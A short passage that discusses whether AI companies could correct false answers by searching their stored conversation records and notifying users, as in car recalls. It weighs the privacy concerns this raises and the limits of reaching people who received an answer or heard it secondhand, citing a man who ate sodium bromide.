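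AI companies that keep records of conversations could go further and notify users, as carmakers do when they recall cars. For a shared error, a company could search its records for the false statement and send the same correction to everyone who received it. Searching conversations would raise privacy concerns, particularly when they involve health, and the correction would miss anyone who had heard the claim from a friend. For scattered errors, the company would have to check each conversation separately, and could write to the man who ate sodium bromide only if it had noticed what was wrong with the answer he received.
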